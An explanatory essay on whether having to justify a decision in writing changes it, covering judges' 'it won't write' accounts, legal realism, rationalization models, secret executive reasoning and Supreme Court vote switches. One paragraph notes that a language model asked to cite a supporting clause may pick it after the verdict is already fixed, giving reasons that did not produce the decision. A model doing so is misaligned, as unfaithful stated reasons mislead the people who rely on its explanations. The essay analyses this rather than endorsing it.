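# Does having to justify a decision in writing change the decision? Judges, officials and AI systems

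## The claim that some rulings cannot be justified in writing

Appeal courts in the United States often publish an opinion when they decide a case. The opinion sets out the facts, names the statutes and earlier decisions the court relies on, and argues from these to the result. Other decision-makers must also give reasons. Minnesota, for example, requires a trial judge who departs from the state's sentencing guidelines to make written findings on the reasons. A duty to justify is a requirement to state reasons of an accepted kind for a decision. Its most obvious purpose is to inform the parties and later courts, but many judges also believe that it affects the decision itself.

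American judges say "it won't write" of a result that they cannot justify in a written opinion. Oldfather's *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function* (2008) collects several accounts of this. Judge Alvin Rubin described in 1981 how judges read the briefs, study the record, decide to affirm or reverse, begin the opinion, and then find that they cannot reach the desired result "in acceptable professional form". The legal scholar Thomas Baker wrote in 1993 that the phrase meant a tentative vote had not survived the reading of the record, the legal research and the drafting. Judge Richard Posner wrote in 1995 that reasoning which seemed sound in the head may look half-baked on paper, partly because a writer who rereads a draft starts to wonder how an audience would react.

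The claim is that in some cases a judge settles on a result, tries to write an opinion for it, finds that no acceptable opinion will support it, and therefore rules the other way. If the judge had been free to announce the result without reasons, the losing party would have won. In such cases the need to write an opinion constrains the judge, whether or not the new outcome is better. The claim does not cover how often this happens.

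Drafting can also have a milder effect, which Oldfather thinks is more common. The judge still rules for the side that seemed right at the start, but on different grounds. For example, a court may begin by holding that a defendant was not negligent and end by holding that the plaintiff's own negligence bars the claim. The difference matters a great deal to later defendants.

Judges also don't always have to give written reasons. Between 1989 and 1996, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit decided roughly sixty percent of its cases by one-sentence orders. Its rules allow such an order only when the panel is unanimous, leaves the lower decision in place and sees no value in an opinion as precedent. The panel therefore has to write an opinion to reverse a decision, but it can sometimes affirm one without an opinion, even if the opinion "won't write".

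### Hunches first, reasons afterwards

The main challenge to the judges' account came from the American legal realists, a loose group of lawyers and law professors active from about 1930. They were reacting against a view associated with Christopher Columbus Langdell, who became dean of Harvard Law School in 1870. Covell (2000) explains in *Karl N. Llewellyn, American Legal Realism, and the Steadying Factors* that Langdell treated law as a logical science, whose principles a scholar could extract from decided cases and apply to new ones. On that view, a written opinion simply sets out the reasoning that led the judge to the ruling.

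Joseph Hutcheson, himself a judge, reported something different. In *Judgment Intuitive* (1929) he described studying the material, brooding over it and waiting for the hunch, a flash of intuition that connects the question to the decision. The judge goes through the rules and concepts only afterwards, looking for those that will justify the result and satisfy critics. Frank (1930), in *Law and the Modern Mind*, quoted Hutcheson at length and took the description as roughly true of all judges. He argued that people ordinarily start from a vague conclusion and then look for premises, and that becoming a judge does not change this. If he was right, most opinions are rationalizations, giving reasons that support the decision but did not produce it.

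In one of Frank's examples, courts in several states disagreed over whether a drunk and reckless driver who badly injured someone had committed "assault with intent to kill". Some required an actual purpose to kill, and others held that recklessness was enough. A law professor named Tulin compared the penalties. Georgia's reckless driving statute carried a light sentence and Iowa's a heavy one, so the Georgia courts needed the assault charge to punish such drivers severely and the Iowa courts did not. The punishments in the two states were much the same. Frank concluded that the courts had started with the punishment they wanted and worked back to a theory of intent. His conclusion is plausible, but he inferred what the courts wanted from the sentences that resulted.

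The other example comes from the law professors Oliphant and Hewitt. Seattle's school board reportedly made teachers promise not to join a union. A court could uphold this condition by reasoning that someone with no duty to make a contract may attach any terms to it. It could also strike the condition down by reasoning that public officials may not discriminate unreasonably between applicants. Both arguments are valid in form, so the outcome depends on which principle the court starts from. The example illustrates the elasticity of reasons, meaning the degree to which the accepted reasons can support opposite outcomes in the same case. If reasons were completely elastic, a judge with enough ingenuity could justify any ruling in writing.

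Frank did not go that far. He wrote that a person who can find no acceptable premises for a conclusion will reject it and seek another, unless that person is "arbitrary or mad". In a footnote he added that legal rules help judges to check their hunches and also prompt hunches. As evidence that judges decide by hunch, Frank cited a letter by James Kent, a New York judge of the early nineteenth century. Kent explained that he first saw where justice lay and then searched the authorities. He "almost always" found principles to suit his view, though a technical rule might embarrass him "once in a while". The letter is therefore also evidence that the search for authority occasionally got in his way.

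*Skilful legal judgment and varieties of intuition* (Ralli, 2025) treats intuition as a skill that guides the focus of legal work. A judge with decades of practice may well have hunches that already follow the rules.

### Reaching a decision and justifying it

The philosopher Richard Wasserstrom, whose 1961 book Oldfather discusses, separated two things that the realists tended to treat as one. He distinguished the process of discovery, by which a judge comes upon a result, from the process of justification, by which the judge shows that the result is right under the law. A judge might think of a result while watching a sunset, but an opinion that reported the sunset would do nothing to show that the ruling was sound. Martin Golding later compared this with the chemist Kekulé, who said that the ring structure of benzene came to him as he dozed by a fire. Chemists judge the structure by testing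 it, not by asking whether the dream was a good reason for it, and Golding saw the opinion as the law's test of a proposed ruling.

The distinction weakens the realist challenge. Hutcheson's account concerns how judges arrive at results, but a result may still have to pass a test before it becomes a judgment, whatever its source. Reasons that had no part in producing a hunch may therefore still determine whether the judge can rule that way. If a judge can either affirm or reverse, and an acceptable opinion exists for both results, the duty to justify changes nothing and the judge follows the hunch. If an acceptable opinion exists for only one, the duty changes the outcome whenever the hunch favored the other.

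Judges may test their hunches by trying to justify them, but neither Wasserstrom nor Golding shows that any hunch ever fails this test. Oldfather objects that the defence assumes the law is settled enough to rule out some results, when there are often two competing lines of authority. He also doubts that deciding and justifying are separate stages. In his view, the decision starts out broad ("defendant wins"), narrows as the judge writes, and is complete only when the justification is.

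Wasserstrom remarked that judges may adopt a way of reaching decisions because it tends to produce results they can justify. A judge who has learned which rulings can be justified in writing may stop having hunches in favor of rulings that cannot. The duty to give written reasons would then shape outcomes without producing any abandoned drafts, which complicates any attempt to look for its effect.

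### Llewellyn's fourteen steadying factors

Karl Llewellyn, one of the founders of realism, gave the fullest reply to the sceptics. In 1930 he had argued that the rules on paper were an unreliable guide to what courts did. In *The Common Law Tradition* (1960), he tried to restore the confidence of American lawyers, which he believed had collapsed. Many of them had come to believe that appeal courts decided as they pleased. He thought the courts' decisions were "reckonable", or about as predictable as a reasonable business risk, and listed fourteen features of appeal courts that made them so.

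Llewellyn was careful to say what weakened each factor. Becht (1962), in *A Study of "The Common Law Tradition"*, notes that almost every discussion has its "per contra" passage. The table lists the factors in Covell's order, with the qualifications reported by Covell, Becht, the English judge Henry Slesser in Slesser, Ilsley and Kelly (1963), *The "Reckonability" of Appeals*, and the chief justice of Missouri, Hyde, in *Comment* (1962). A dash marks a factor for which they report no qualification.

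| Factor | How it steadies decisions | Llewellyn's qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Law-conditioned officials | Judges are trained lawyers and see issues as lawyers do | – |
| Legal doctrine | It settles clear cases and guides doubtful ones | It often supports a decision either way |
| Known doctrinal techniques | Courts share recognised methods for handling rules and precedents | The methods leave wide discretion |
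| Responsibility for justice | Judges feel a duty to reach a just result | Justice can conflict with doctrine, and its meaning varies between courts |
| One single right answer | Courts proceed as if each case had one correct answer | The idea has had unhappy results |
| An opinion of the court | The court publishes its grounds, which also indicate how it will treat similar cases | An opinion reports the actual process of deciding only by chance |
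| A frozen record from below | No new facts can enter on appeal | Courts sometimes react to facts outside the record |
| Issues limited and phrased in advance | Lawyers narrow the questions before the judges see them | Courts sometimes reformulate badly drawn issues |
| Adversary argument | Opposing lawyers bring out the authorities and the consequences | Many briefs are barely adequate |
| Group decision | Several judges take a broader and less extreme view than one | – |
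| Judicial security and honesty | Judges have protection against people who resent their rulings | – |
| A known bench | Lawyers can learn the habits of particular judges | The habits can change, sometimes fast |
| The general period style | Courts of one era share a way of working | The deductive "formal style" of the late nineteenth century hid the judges' choices and made results harder to foresee |
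| Professional judicial office | The office pushes its holder towards impartiality and honest use of precedent | Judges' personalities differ greatly |

The qualification on the written opinion comes from a later passage of the book, where Llewellyn went further and denied that an opinion's function is to report how the judge decided. He thus accepted Hutcheson's description of how judges decide while still holding that the written opinion constrains them. In his view, an opinion should give the grounds that support the ruling, and those grounds also bear on the next case. The legal theorist Frederick Schauer later built a theory of reason-giving around this idea. According to Cohen's *Llewellyn's Lea-Ways* (1962), the sceptics saw legal style and form as a cover for naked power, while Llewellyn saw them as psychological forces that restrain the person using them, often without that person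 noticing.

Llewellyn's own premises leave it unclear how much having to justify a ruling in writing restrains courts. He counted sixty-four techniques that courts use on precedents and called the list incomplete. According to Cooperrider's review *Llewellyn* (1961), Llewellyn had long held that in any case worth appealing, competent lawyers can make a letter-perfect legal argument for either side. In such a case, legal doctrine alone cannot stop a court from justifying either result in writing. Llewellyn answered that courts also look for the good sense of the type of situation before them, and that a rule is a safe guide to the result when applying it makes sense. But he freely admitted that he and the courts often disagreed about what made sense in a situation, which led Cooperrider to suspect that good sense can support either side, just as doctrine can.

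Llewellyn estimated that eight in ten appeals have a practically predetermined answer, and Justice Benjamin Cardozo had said nine in ten. In most of those appeals a trained judge's hunch will agree with the law, so the duty to justify has nothing to correct. In the most open of the remaining cases, the judge could write a justification for either result. The duty can therefore change the decision only in a fairly narrow set of cases, where the law clearly supports one result but something in the case pulls the judge toward the other. On this reckoning, judges should seldom find that "it won't write", which fits Kent's "once in a while".

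Llewellyn's evidence does not isolate that band. He worked mainly from published opinions, and in an Illinois sample he counted thirty-nine plain citations of earlier cases as authority and fifteen uses of the more inventive techniques. A court that decided by hunch and then picked convenient precedents could produce the same count. Cohen objected that Llewellyn judged the good sense of decisions only after reading them, and proposed asking lawyers to predict rulings beforehand. Even if that test succeeded, it would vindicate the fourteen factors only as a group, because judges with similar training and known habits might be quite predictable even if they never wrote opinions.

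### Outcomes, quality and honesty

Three questions about reason-giving are easy to confuse: whether the duty to justify changes which outcomes people choose, whether it makes those outcomes better, and whether the stated reasons are the real ones. The third question is about faithfulness, the degree to which a stated reason describes what produced the decision.

Hutcheson and Frank gave evidence mostly about faithfulness. Having to give reasons can change a decision even if the reasons given are not the real ones. Suppose a judge is angry with a defendant and wants to impose ten years, but the accepted grounds for severity, such as the gravity of the offence, support six at most. The judge imposes six and writes about gravity. The stated reason is unfaithful, since anger drove the sentence up, but having to state a reason shortened it by four years. Conversely, a judge may candidly report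 the reason for a ruling that would have been the same with no duty to explain it.

A changed outcome is not necessarily better, either. Oldfather warns that writing may simply make a judge more confident, or may lead the judge down one line of argument and away from considerations that deserved weight. In the sentencing case, whether six years is better than ten depends on whether the accepted grounds are good ones. It also matters in itself that the written reasons are the real ones. If an appeal court is moved by something its opinions never mention, a trial judge can follow those opinions exactly and still be reversed.

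Developers and users now also ask language models, programs that generate text piece by piece, to cite the rule or policy clause that supports a decision, such as the clause that a deleted post broke or the section of a benefits code that rules out a claim. Such citation may be decision-first, with the answer in effect fixed before the model selects a clause, much as Hutcheson chose his authorities after the hunch. Making the model print the clause before the verdict does not rule this out, because the verdict it was already likely to give may have influenced which clause it printed. A model that gives its verdict and then a citation in a single pass also cannot go back and change the verdict, as a judge can by throwing away a draft that fails and ruling for the other side.

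## How a duty to justify could bind someone who rationalizes

A duty to justify can change a ruling when the search for reasons fails, even if every judge settles on a result first, as Hutcheson and Frank thought. Cherepanov, Feddersen and Sandroni (2013) turned this idea into a formal theory of choice in *Rationalization*. They start from the psychoanalyst Ernest Jones's 1908 claim that people feel they must be able to give a connected and logical account of what they do. Psychologists have often stressed how easily people come up with such accounts, but Cherepanov and colleagues point out that rationalizing can affect what people choose only if they sometimes fail to find one.

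### Choosing the best outcome that has a reason

The decision-maker in the theory, Dee, has a set of rationales as well as preferences among her options. A rationale is a story on which some options are better than others, and its ranking may differ completely from her preferences. She can rationalize an option if at least one rationale she accepts ranks it above every other available option. If B is the set of available options and ψ(B) is the set of those she can rationalize, Dee chooses the option in ψ(B) that she likes best.

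Dee can choose her favorite option if even one rationale ranks it first, though all her others rank it last. She never weighs the rationales against each other, and the one she ends up with may reveal little about her motives. The theory is therefore consistent with nearly everything the realists claimed about faithfulness. She has to give up her favorite only if no rationale ranks it first, in which case she takes the best of the remaining options. One example in the paper is a manager who has the opportunity and the incentive to commit fraud but holds back for lack of a convincing story that would make it legitimate.

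A judge's choice has the same structure as Dee's. Dee has to convince only herself, while a judge's opinion also has to satisfy other lawyers, so the legal profession largely settles which reasons a judge may use.

Whether Dee can justify an option depends on what else is available. Given a choice between work and a movie, she goes to the movie. When she could also visit a relative in hospital, she stays at work. Standard economics treats this as inconsistent, since the extra option should not make work more attractive than the movie. But Dee has two rationales. The first is that her work is pressing and comes before everything else. The second is that the work can wait, a hospital visit ranks highest, and the movie ranks above work. If she can't visit the hospital, she can use the second rationale to justify the movie. If she can, neither rationale justifies the movie, and the second would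 require the visit, which she likes least. She therefore uses the first and stays at work.

A duty to justify should constrain officials more when they have to discuss the alternatives. If an official can justify an option against many alternatives, she can also justify it against fewer of them, but not always the reverse. For example, someone may be able to justify a killing if the only alternative is to die, but not if a third course would save everyone. The law professor Ashley Deeks, in *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020), describes an American executive order that requires federal agencies to explain why a planned rule is preferable to the other possibilities. An agency would find this much harder than giving some reason in favor of the rule.

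The theory rules out some patterns of choice. Suppose a judge picks full damages over partial damages when those are the only options, and picks full damages again from a list of full, partial, none and a retrial. Under the theory, the judge would not then pick partial damages from a list of full, partial and none. The judge had a reason for full damages on the longer list, and so has one on this list too. If the judge also has a reason for partial damages on this list, the judge had one in the two-way choice as well, and preferred full damages there.

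Inferring constraints from choices is much harder. Cherepanov and colleagues discuss a 1979 experiment by Snyder and others, in which people could watch a movie alone or next to a person in a wheelchair. When both screens showed the same movie, they disproportionately sat with the person in the wheelchair. When the movies differed, they disproportionately sat alone. The natural interpretation is that they wanted to avoid the person and used the difference between the movies as an excuse. The same choices also fit people who would have liked the company but felt unable to justify it when the movies differed. That sounds far-fetched, but ruling it out requires assuming that people could justify sitting with the person in the wheelchair.

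If someone's choices show no such reversals, an observer can infer nothing about their preferences without further assumptions, because constraints could in principle have dictated every choice. The same difficulty arises in studying judges, since a long run of rulings that follow the law could come from judges who wanted those results or from judges who wanted others but could not justify them.

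### Putting a price on the justification

In this theory an option either has a rationale or lacks one. But an able judge can write something in support of most results, with more or less effort. A more realistic model gives each justification a burden with two parts. The drafting burden is the effort needed to produce an acceptable justification for an outcome. The commitment burden is the disadvantage to the author of having the stated reason apply to later cases too. The judge chooses the outcome that is worth most after subtracting both. The original theory is the extreme case, in which a justification carries either no burden or a prohibitive one.

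In an invented example, a judge who sympathizes with an injured plaintiff can award full, partial or no damages, and values these outcomes at 10, 7 and 2. The precedents weigh against full damages, so drafting an opinion that awards them would take 6 units of effort, measured on the same scale. Justifying partial damages would take 1 unit, and justifying no damages would take none.

| Situation | Full damages | Partial damages | No damages | The judge awards |
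|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to justify | 10 | 7 | 2 | Full |
| Drafting costs of 6, 1 and 0 | 4 | 6 | 2 | Partial |
| Drafting costs cut to a tenth | 9.4 | 6.9 | 2 | Full |
| Drafting costs cut to a tenth, and a commitment cost of 8 for full damages | 1.4 | 6.9 | 2 | Partial |

The judge prefers full damages to partial damages by 3 points, and gives them up if justifying them takes more than 3 points of extra effort. Originally it takes 5 points extra, so the judge gives them up. Reducing the effort of all drafting by just over 40 percent would bring the extra below 3 points and reverse the result, and law clerks or AI systems that draft opinions might well provide that reduction.

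Making an opinion easier to draft does not reduce the burden of being committed to its reasons in later cases. Suppose the only reason that supports full damages here would also require them in many later cases where the judge thinks they would be excessive. If avoiding that is worth 8 points to the judge, full damages become the least attractive of the three outcomes, however quickly the opinion can be drafted.

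The arithmetic does not show that partial damages were the right award. The plaintiff may have deserved full damages, and the opinion awarding them may have been hard to write only because no court had dealt with such an injury before.

The example also shows that the duty can fail to restrain a judge with a strong preference. A judge who valued full damages at 20 would award them in every row of the table. If real judges resemble this one at all, having to give reasons should restrain those with mild preferences more than those with strong ones.

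### What makes a reason costly

Much of the work of drafting is thinking. Deeks argues that officials who have to put their reasons in writing will spend longer on the decision, pay more attention to its limits, consult experts and imagine having to defend it. She quotes Frederick Schauer, who argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that the time it takes to give reasons may itself reduce haste. Schauer added that the duty drives out illegitimate reasons when they are the only plausible explanation for an outcome, presumably because nobody wants to write them down.

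Unlike the costs in the table, deliberation can change the 10, the 7 and the 2. A judge who rereads the record while drafting may find that the injury was less serious than it seemed. Full damages may then drop from 10 to 5, and the judge no longer wants to award them. Another judge may still want to award full damages but be unable to defend them. Both might say "it won't write", but only the first has learned anything about the case.

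People can also write a justification without deliberating much. Deeks cites the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber among the sceptics. They found that people who reason about their own opinions tend to look for support and ignore opposing arguments, unless they expect to have to answer them. Deeks also cites experiments suggesting that giving reasons helps people with analytical tasks but makes them worse at intuitive ones.

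Giving a reason can constrain later decisions because a reason is more general than the decision it supports. If a judge rules for a tenant "because the landlord promised to fix the roof", the reason covers every tenant whose landlord made such a promise. Schauer argued in *Giving Reasons* that even in ordinary conversation, someone who gives a reason makes a "prima facie" commitment to decide later cases in the same way. Other considerations can outweigh the commitment, but the speaker is then expected to explain the departure. Deeks gives the example of a president who decides not to target a member of the militant group al-Shabaab because the 2001 law authorizing military force does not extend to the group. That reason also protects the group's other members and probably those of similar groups, and abandoning it would hurt the president politically.

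Having to stand by a stated reason could constrain even a thoroughly biased judge. Schauer (2009), in *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, illustrates Llewellyn's early views with a judge who believes that mining companies should win because they are mining companies. This judge would side with the company whether it was seeking an injunction against a miners' union or defending itself against a neighboring landowner who claimed property damage. But no court accepts "because it is a mining company" as a reason. If the judge grants the injunction on the ground that landowners deserve swift protection from anyone who interferes with the use of their land, the neighbor can quote that ground if dust from the mine damages the crops. The judge can say that dust is different from pickets, but that requires another reason, which will also apply to further cases.

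A judge who will hear many similar cases has more to lose from giving a careless reason than one who retires next month, unless the retiring judge cares how successors will use that reason.

Judges may also stick to their earlier reasons from a less admirable motive. *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (Eyster, Li and Ridout, 2021) formally models people who rationalize their past choices, including some that were mistakes in hindsight. It predicts that sunk costs, which a sensible person would ignore, will affect what these people choose next. A judge with this habit might follow an earlier opinion to keep believing that it was right. The opinion would then constrain later rulings just as firmly if it was wrong.

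Readers make it riskier to give a weak reason. Deeks lists five audiences for a court's opinion: the parties and their lawyers, the higher court, other judges, Congress and the public. The higher court can reverse the ruling, and Congress can change the law. The others can criticize the opinion, which matters to judges who care about their professional reputation.

The risk of reversal alone can change the decision. Suppose drafting takes no effort in the damages case, but half the time an appeal court would overturn full damages as poorly reasoned and leave the plaintiff with nothing. Full damages are then worth 10 or 2 to the judge with equal chances, or 6 on average. Partial damages are worth 7, so the judge does better with them if they would survive an appeal. An appeal court can also reverse an unexplained ruling, but it has less information to work with. American courts go further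 with government agencies and strike down decisions that lack an acceptable reason.

Whether readers make a writer more careful may depend on whether the writer knows their views. According to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whom Deeks cites, people who must answer to an audience tend to criticize their own reasoning in advance if they don't know what the audience thinks, but tend to shift their reasons toward its views if they do. A trial judge who knows the appeal court's sympathies may therefore just write what that court would like to read.

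### When nobody outside reads the reasons

National security raises the question of what remains of these pressures when the public, and often the courts and Congress, cannot see the reasons. The American government decides in secret, for example, whether to carry out a covert action or whether to hold or release a wartime detainee. Deeks shows that officials often write down justifications for such decisions anyway, sometimes because a statute requires it and sometimes because the executive branch requires it of itself. She argues that secret reasons are better than none, though she does not claim they are as good as public ones.

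Even an official who rationalizes must still have the justification drafted. A memorandum may pass through several layers of an agency and then through other agencies, whose staff criticize and rewrite it. Deeks thinks this process leads to sounder decisions. It also rules out at least the most selfish ones, because most officials would balk at, for example, a plan to invade an oil-rich country for the stated purpose of enriching the president.

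Secret reasons can still commit the person who gives them, though more weakly. Deeks imagines that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officer, can freely decide which detainees to release, and gives secret reasons for releasing a prominent one. Officials in the Defense, State and Justice departments and the CIA know those reasons and expect similar cases to be decided the same way. If the chairman later gives a reason that flatly contradicts them, these officials will at least demand an explanation. They usually can't overrule a superior, but they can stall, complain to colleagues or leak.

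Even when officials give their reasons in secret, they can imagine the public reading them, because the reasons might leak. A former CIA lawyer described a "Washington Post test" for covert programs, which is to consider how Americans would react if they read about the program in the newspaper. Classified records also become public automatically after twenty-five years, with some exceptions, so officials may give some thought to historians. Deeks calls this a weak but real constraint.

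Giving reasons to an internal audience has sometimes failed badly. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, government lawyers wrote secret opinions approving harsh interrogation methods, and other officials relied on those opinions for several years. Deeks also mentions the 2003 decision to disband the Iraqi army, where the internal audience was likewise a poor substitute for the public. She thinks the danger is greatest when a decision comes from the president, because subordinates have little room to object.

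Some secret reasons barely count as reasons. An official who classifies a document has to state a reason, but may do so by writing "section 1.4(b)", which refers to a category in the executive order on classification. Deeks doubts that citing a rule without explanation improves the decision. The citation takes no effort to write, and it commits the official to very little, since the category is broad and the official does not explain why the document falls into it.

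Groups can also limit how far their stated reasons commit them in later decisions. When lawyers from several agencies meet to advise the National Security Council, they sometimes agree that a program is lawful without agreeing on why. The legal scholar Rebecca Ingber, whom Deeks quotes, describes how they settle on the simplest statement that enough of them can accept. This leaves each agency free to argue what it likes next time. But if the group had to agree on full reasons, it might be unable to decide at all.

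Deeks relies mostly on examples, plausible reasoning and the accounts of former officials, who have some interest in describing their own deliberations as careful. She does not compare decisions for which officials gave secret reasons with similar decisions for which they gave none. Perhaps the strongest evidence is an objection she expects from the executive branch, that reasons create precedents, which make it harder to change course quickly when threats change. If officials could easily set aside their stated reasons, they would not need to worry about this.

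### If the reasons fit every outcome

This assumes that some outcomes are harder to justify than others. If the accepted reasons can support any outcome, every option belongs to ψ(B) and Dee takes her favorite. In the damages case, if all the awards were equally hard to justify, at 1 each, the judge would compare 9, 6 and 1 and award full damages, as he or she would with no duty to justify.

Many American lawyers think the law is close to this condition. Schauer (2008) reported that sophisticated lawyers tend to side with the realists and to see the citation of authorities in an opinion as little more than decoration. Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers* (2006), notes that the philosopher Brian Leiter identifies legal realism with scepticism about whether rules constrain decisions. Such sceptics think that legal rules and precedents don't determine the outcome, so something else has to.

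More reasons may also become available over time. Tushnet (2026), in *First-, Second-, and Third-Order Reasons in Legal Institutions*, describes how. A supreme court wants police chiefs to make good decisions about permits for demonstrations, but it cannot review every case. It notices that they make many mistakes when they consider how a hostile crowd might react, so it tells them to ignore hostile crowds altogether. Then a case arises where the crowd is so dangerous that the court itself would have refused the permit. The court can let the permit stand, though it thinks the decision wrong, or make an exception.

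If the court makes an exception, a police chief who dislikes a later demonstration can argue that the situation is close enough to the exceptional case. In Dee's terms, every exception adds a rationale. The court will also want to qualify the exception when it gives the wrong result. The rule may end up with exceptions, qualifications and limits to the qualifications, and constrain police chiefs little more than an instruction to do whatever is best. Tushnet admits that he cannot prove this, but he has a strong sense that it happens in one area of law after another.

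The usual reply is that reasons on both sides are seldom equally good. A lawyer may be able to write a competent brief for either party, as Llewellyn believed, but one brief may rest on a long line of recent decisions and the other on a dissent and an analogy to shipping law. The judge can use the weaker argument, but must explain away more cases and risks more criticism. Legal reasons can therefore support either outcome and still make one harder to justify. Even Leiter does not seem to think legal reasoning is unconstrained, since Sherwin cites an article in which Leiter and Jules Coleman defend certain qualified kinds of legal objectivity.

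Reasons that are equally easy to write can also commit the writer to very different results in later cases. Either of two principles would decide the Seattle teachers' case. The principle that upholds the ban on union members would also allow the school board to hire only members of one church, and a judge who dislikes unions may dislike that even more. The rival principle, against unreasonable discrimination, would open the way for every disappointed applicant to sue.

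A determined sceptic could reply that if legal reasons are elastic today, they will be elastic when the next case comes up, and the judge can then explain why churches differ from unions. Giving reasons would therefore commit a judge least where reasons are most elastic. This seems right, and it means that commitment cannot make the duty to justify binding if reasons are completely elastic. But if distinguishing an old case takes some effort and loses the judge some credibility, earlier reasons still constrain the judge, and the constraint grows with each further distinction.

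Judges can also reduce the commitment in advance by writing narrowly. An opinion that awards full damages "on the unusual facts of this case" hardly commits the judge to anything. It is also less convincing, since the losing party will ask which facts were unusual and why they matter. If the judge answers, the reason becomes general again. So judges usually have some difficulty finding a reason that is both persuasive and easy to escape.

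Elasticity therefore defeats the duty to justify to a greater or lesser degree, probably depending on the area of law. Schauer observed in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* that few judges would deny having a view of the right outcome before they consult the law, and that the disagreement is over how far legal doctrine then constrains that view. No formal model can settle this, because the answer depends on how large the costs actually are.

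### Constraints that make decisions worse

Cherepanov and colleagues end their paper without settling whether Dee is better off for being constrained. They imagine that she wants a life-saving medical procedure but would refuse it because of a moral prohibition. Should someone acting on her behalf follow what she wants or what she would choose? The theory can show that the two conflict, but not which is better for her.

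For judges, one danger comes from the generality that makes reasons binding. Schauer argued in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), which Sherwin summarizes and answers, that a court deciding one dispute is badly placed to make rules for thousands of others. The facts of that dispute are vivid, so the judge is likely to overestimate how typical they are. The parties' framing of the problem can hide other considerations. The judge also wants to do justice to the people in the courtroom, and so will be drawn to the rule that most directly produces the right result for them, even if it produces wrong results later.

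Suppose the judge in the damages case, despite the effort of drafting, finds a sweeping principle that supports full damages. Even if the plaintiff deserves them, later courts may feel bound to follow the principle, and may extend it by analogy to cases even less like this one. Where the principle gives a clear answer, the parties will tend to settle rather than pay for a trial, so courts will have few chances to notice that the answer is wrong.

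Courts can also err in the other direction. A rule that is right 99 percent of the time may be a very good rule, but the people it treats badly are the ones most likely to sue. A judge who mainly sees the other 1 percent of cases may conclude that the rule is defective and write reasons for changing it.

Schauer recommended that courts decide on narrow grounds and put off announcing general rules until they have seen enough cases. A bad reason should then do less damage. But a narrow reason would also commit the judge to less in later cases, which would remove some of the pressure not to favor a party whom no general reason supports. Courts probably cannot keep all of that constraint without also making some bad rules.

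Sherwin finds Schauer's worries persuasive but thinks he overlooks some habits of common-law judges that reduce the problem. Judges who look for precedents and analogies have to read about other disputes, which reminds them that their case is only one of many. They can also wait until several courts have endorsed a rule before treating it as binding, and they can overrule it when conditions change. Sherwin says she has no data, and neither she nor Schauer claims to know how large the harm is. Schauer also does not conclude that legislatures make better rules, since they too react to striking events.

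A duty to justify could also harm good judgments that are hard to put into words. Psychologists call it "verbal overshadowing" when trying to explain a judgment makes it worse. Oldfather believes that writing usually improves a judicial decision or does it no harm, and he is cautious about applying laboratory results to courts. But he thinks overshadowing could affect decisions that depend on complicated facts and on impressions the judge can't articulate. A trial judge who has watched a witness for two days may have a sound sense that the witness is lying but no acceptable way to explain it. If the duty to justify pushes the judge toward a finding that is easier to explain, the decision gets worse. Judges often don't write opinions for such decisions, which limits the harm.

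The work and risks involved in writing reasons raise the question of whether courts must always give them. Contrary to the general view, Zamir (2024) argues in *With no reason* that the parties to a civil dispute should be able to agree to a ruling without reasons if the court approves. This would relieve overburdened courts. He also discusses the likely effects on litigants and judges, and ways to reduce the drawbacks.

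In the damages example, such an agreement would let the judge award full damages without having to defend them or repeat them in later cases. That would help a plaintiff with a sympathetic story and weak precedents, so the defendant should refuse. Because both sides have to agree, these agreements would probably occur mostly when neither side can tell which way the judge leans, or when the law is so open that having to give reasons would rule out few decisions.

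The parties' consent does not protect everyone with an interest in the reasons. Future litigants would lose a precedent, and lawyers would have less to go on when advising clients. The requirement of court approval could help, because a judge could insist on writing an opinion in a case that raises a new point of law. But the agreement would also spare the judge the work of writing one.

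## What judges report and what court records show

Several American appeal judges have written that drafting an opinion made them change a ruling. Patricia Wald, who joined the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., in 1979 and led it from 1986 to 1991, gave one of the plainest accounts in *The Rhetoric of Results and the Results of Rhetoric* (1995). Judges may agree on a result after reading the briefs and hearing the lawyers, she wrote, but the true test comes when one of them has to reason it out on paper. She called it "not so unusual" for the writer to change the rationale, or even the result, because "it just won't write".

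Other judges put the frequency differently. Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court wrote in 1957 that judges often find their tentative views will not jell in the writing. Frank Coffin, a federal appeals judge in New England, wrote in 1980 that this happened sometimes. None of them gave a count, and Wald's remark covers changes of rationale as well as result, so it could be true even if the rationale changed far more often than the result.

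Judges also have an interest in believing that writing disciplines them. Wald thought they write opinions partly to shore up their "arguably shaky authority" to tell elected leaders what to do, and a story about drafts that could not be made to work helps with that. But she also admitted that in virtually all cases the judge shapes the raw material and picks her rhetoric to foreshadow the result. Her candor makes her account more credible, but it is still a report of her own thinking.

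### Two authors who changed sides

The private papers of Supreme Court justices provide a check on such testimony because they often record how the justices voted before anyone drafted an opinion. After hearing a case, the nine justices vote in a closed conference. The chief justice, or the most senior justice in the majority if the chief is not in it, chooses who writes the opinion. The author circulates a draft, the others join it or write their own, and justices can change their votes until the Court announces its decision.

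*Lee v. Weisman* (1992) was about clergy-led prayers at public school graduations. The justices first voted 5–4 to allow them, and Chief Justice William Rehnquist assigned the opinion to Anthony Kennedy. After several months, Kennedy told Justice Harry Blackmun, one of the four dissenters, that "my draft looked quite wrong", according to The New York Times, which got an early look at Blackmun's papers in 2004. Kennedy had written a new draft that declared the prayers unconstitutional. As the senior justice in the new majority, Blackmun let Kennedy's draft become the majority opinion, according to Education Week's *Change of Heart* (2004). The Court issued it on June 24, 1992, after further exchanges among the justices.

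Kennedy's memo fits the judges' phrase unusually well, because he abandoned the result himself and blamed the draft. But the four justices he left behind published a dissent arguing that the prayers should be upheld, so such an opinion could be written. Kennedy's draft failed by his own standards. It is unclear whether he could not find acceptable reasons or came to see the case differently while he looked for them.

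Kennedy also changed his mind that spring in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. Five justices had voted to uphold provisions of a restrictive Pennsylvania abortion law, and the constitutional right to abortion seemed likely to fall. Kennedy then joined two colleagues in a secret effort to preserve that right. The Times's account of this change doesn't mention a failed draft. His conference votes may simply not have been very firm.

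In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Congress had only a limited right to interfere with the "traditional" functions of state and local government, which protected states and cities from the federal minimum wage. Blackmun was a reluctant member of that majority, according to Time. The question in *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority* was whether a city's transit system had the same protection. The justices heard the case in March 1984, and Blackmun was assigned to write the opinion in the transit authority's favor, but he ended up siding against it.

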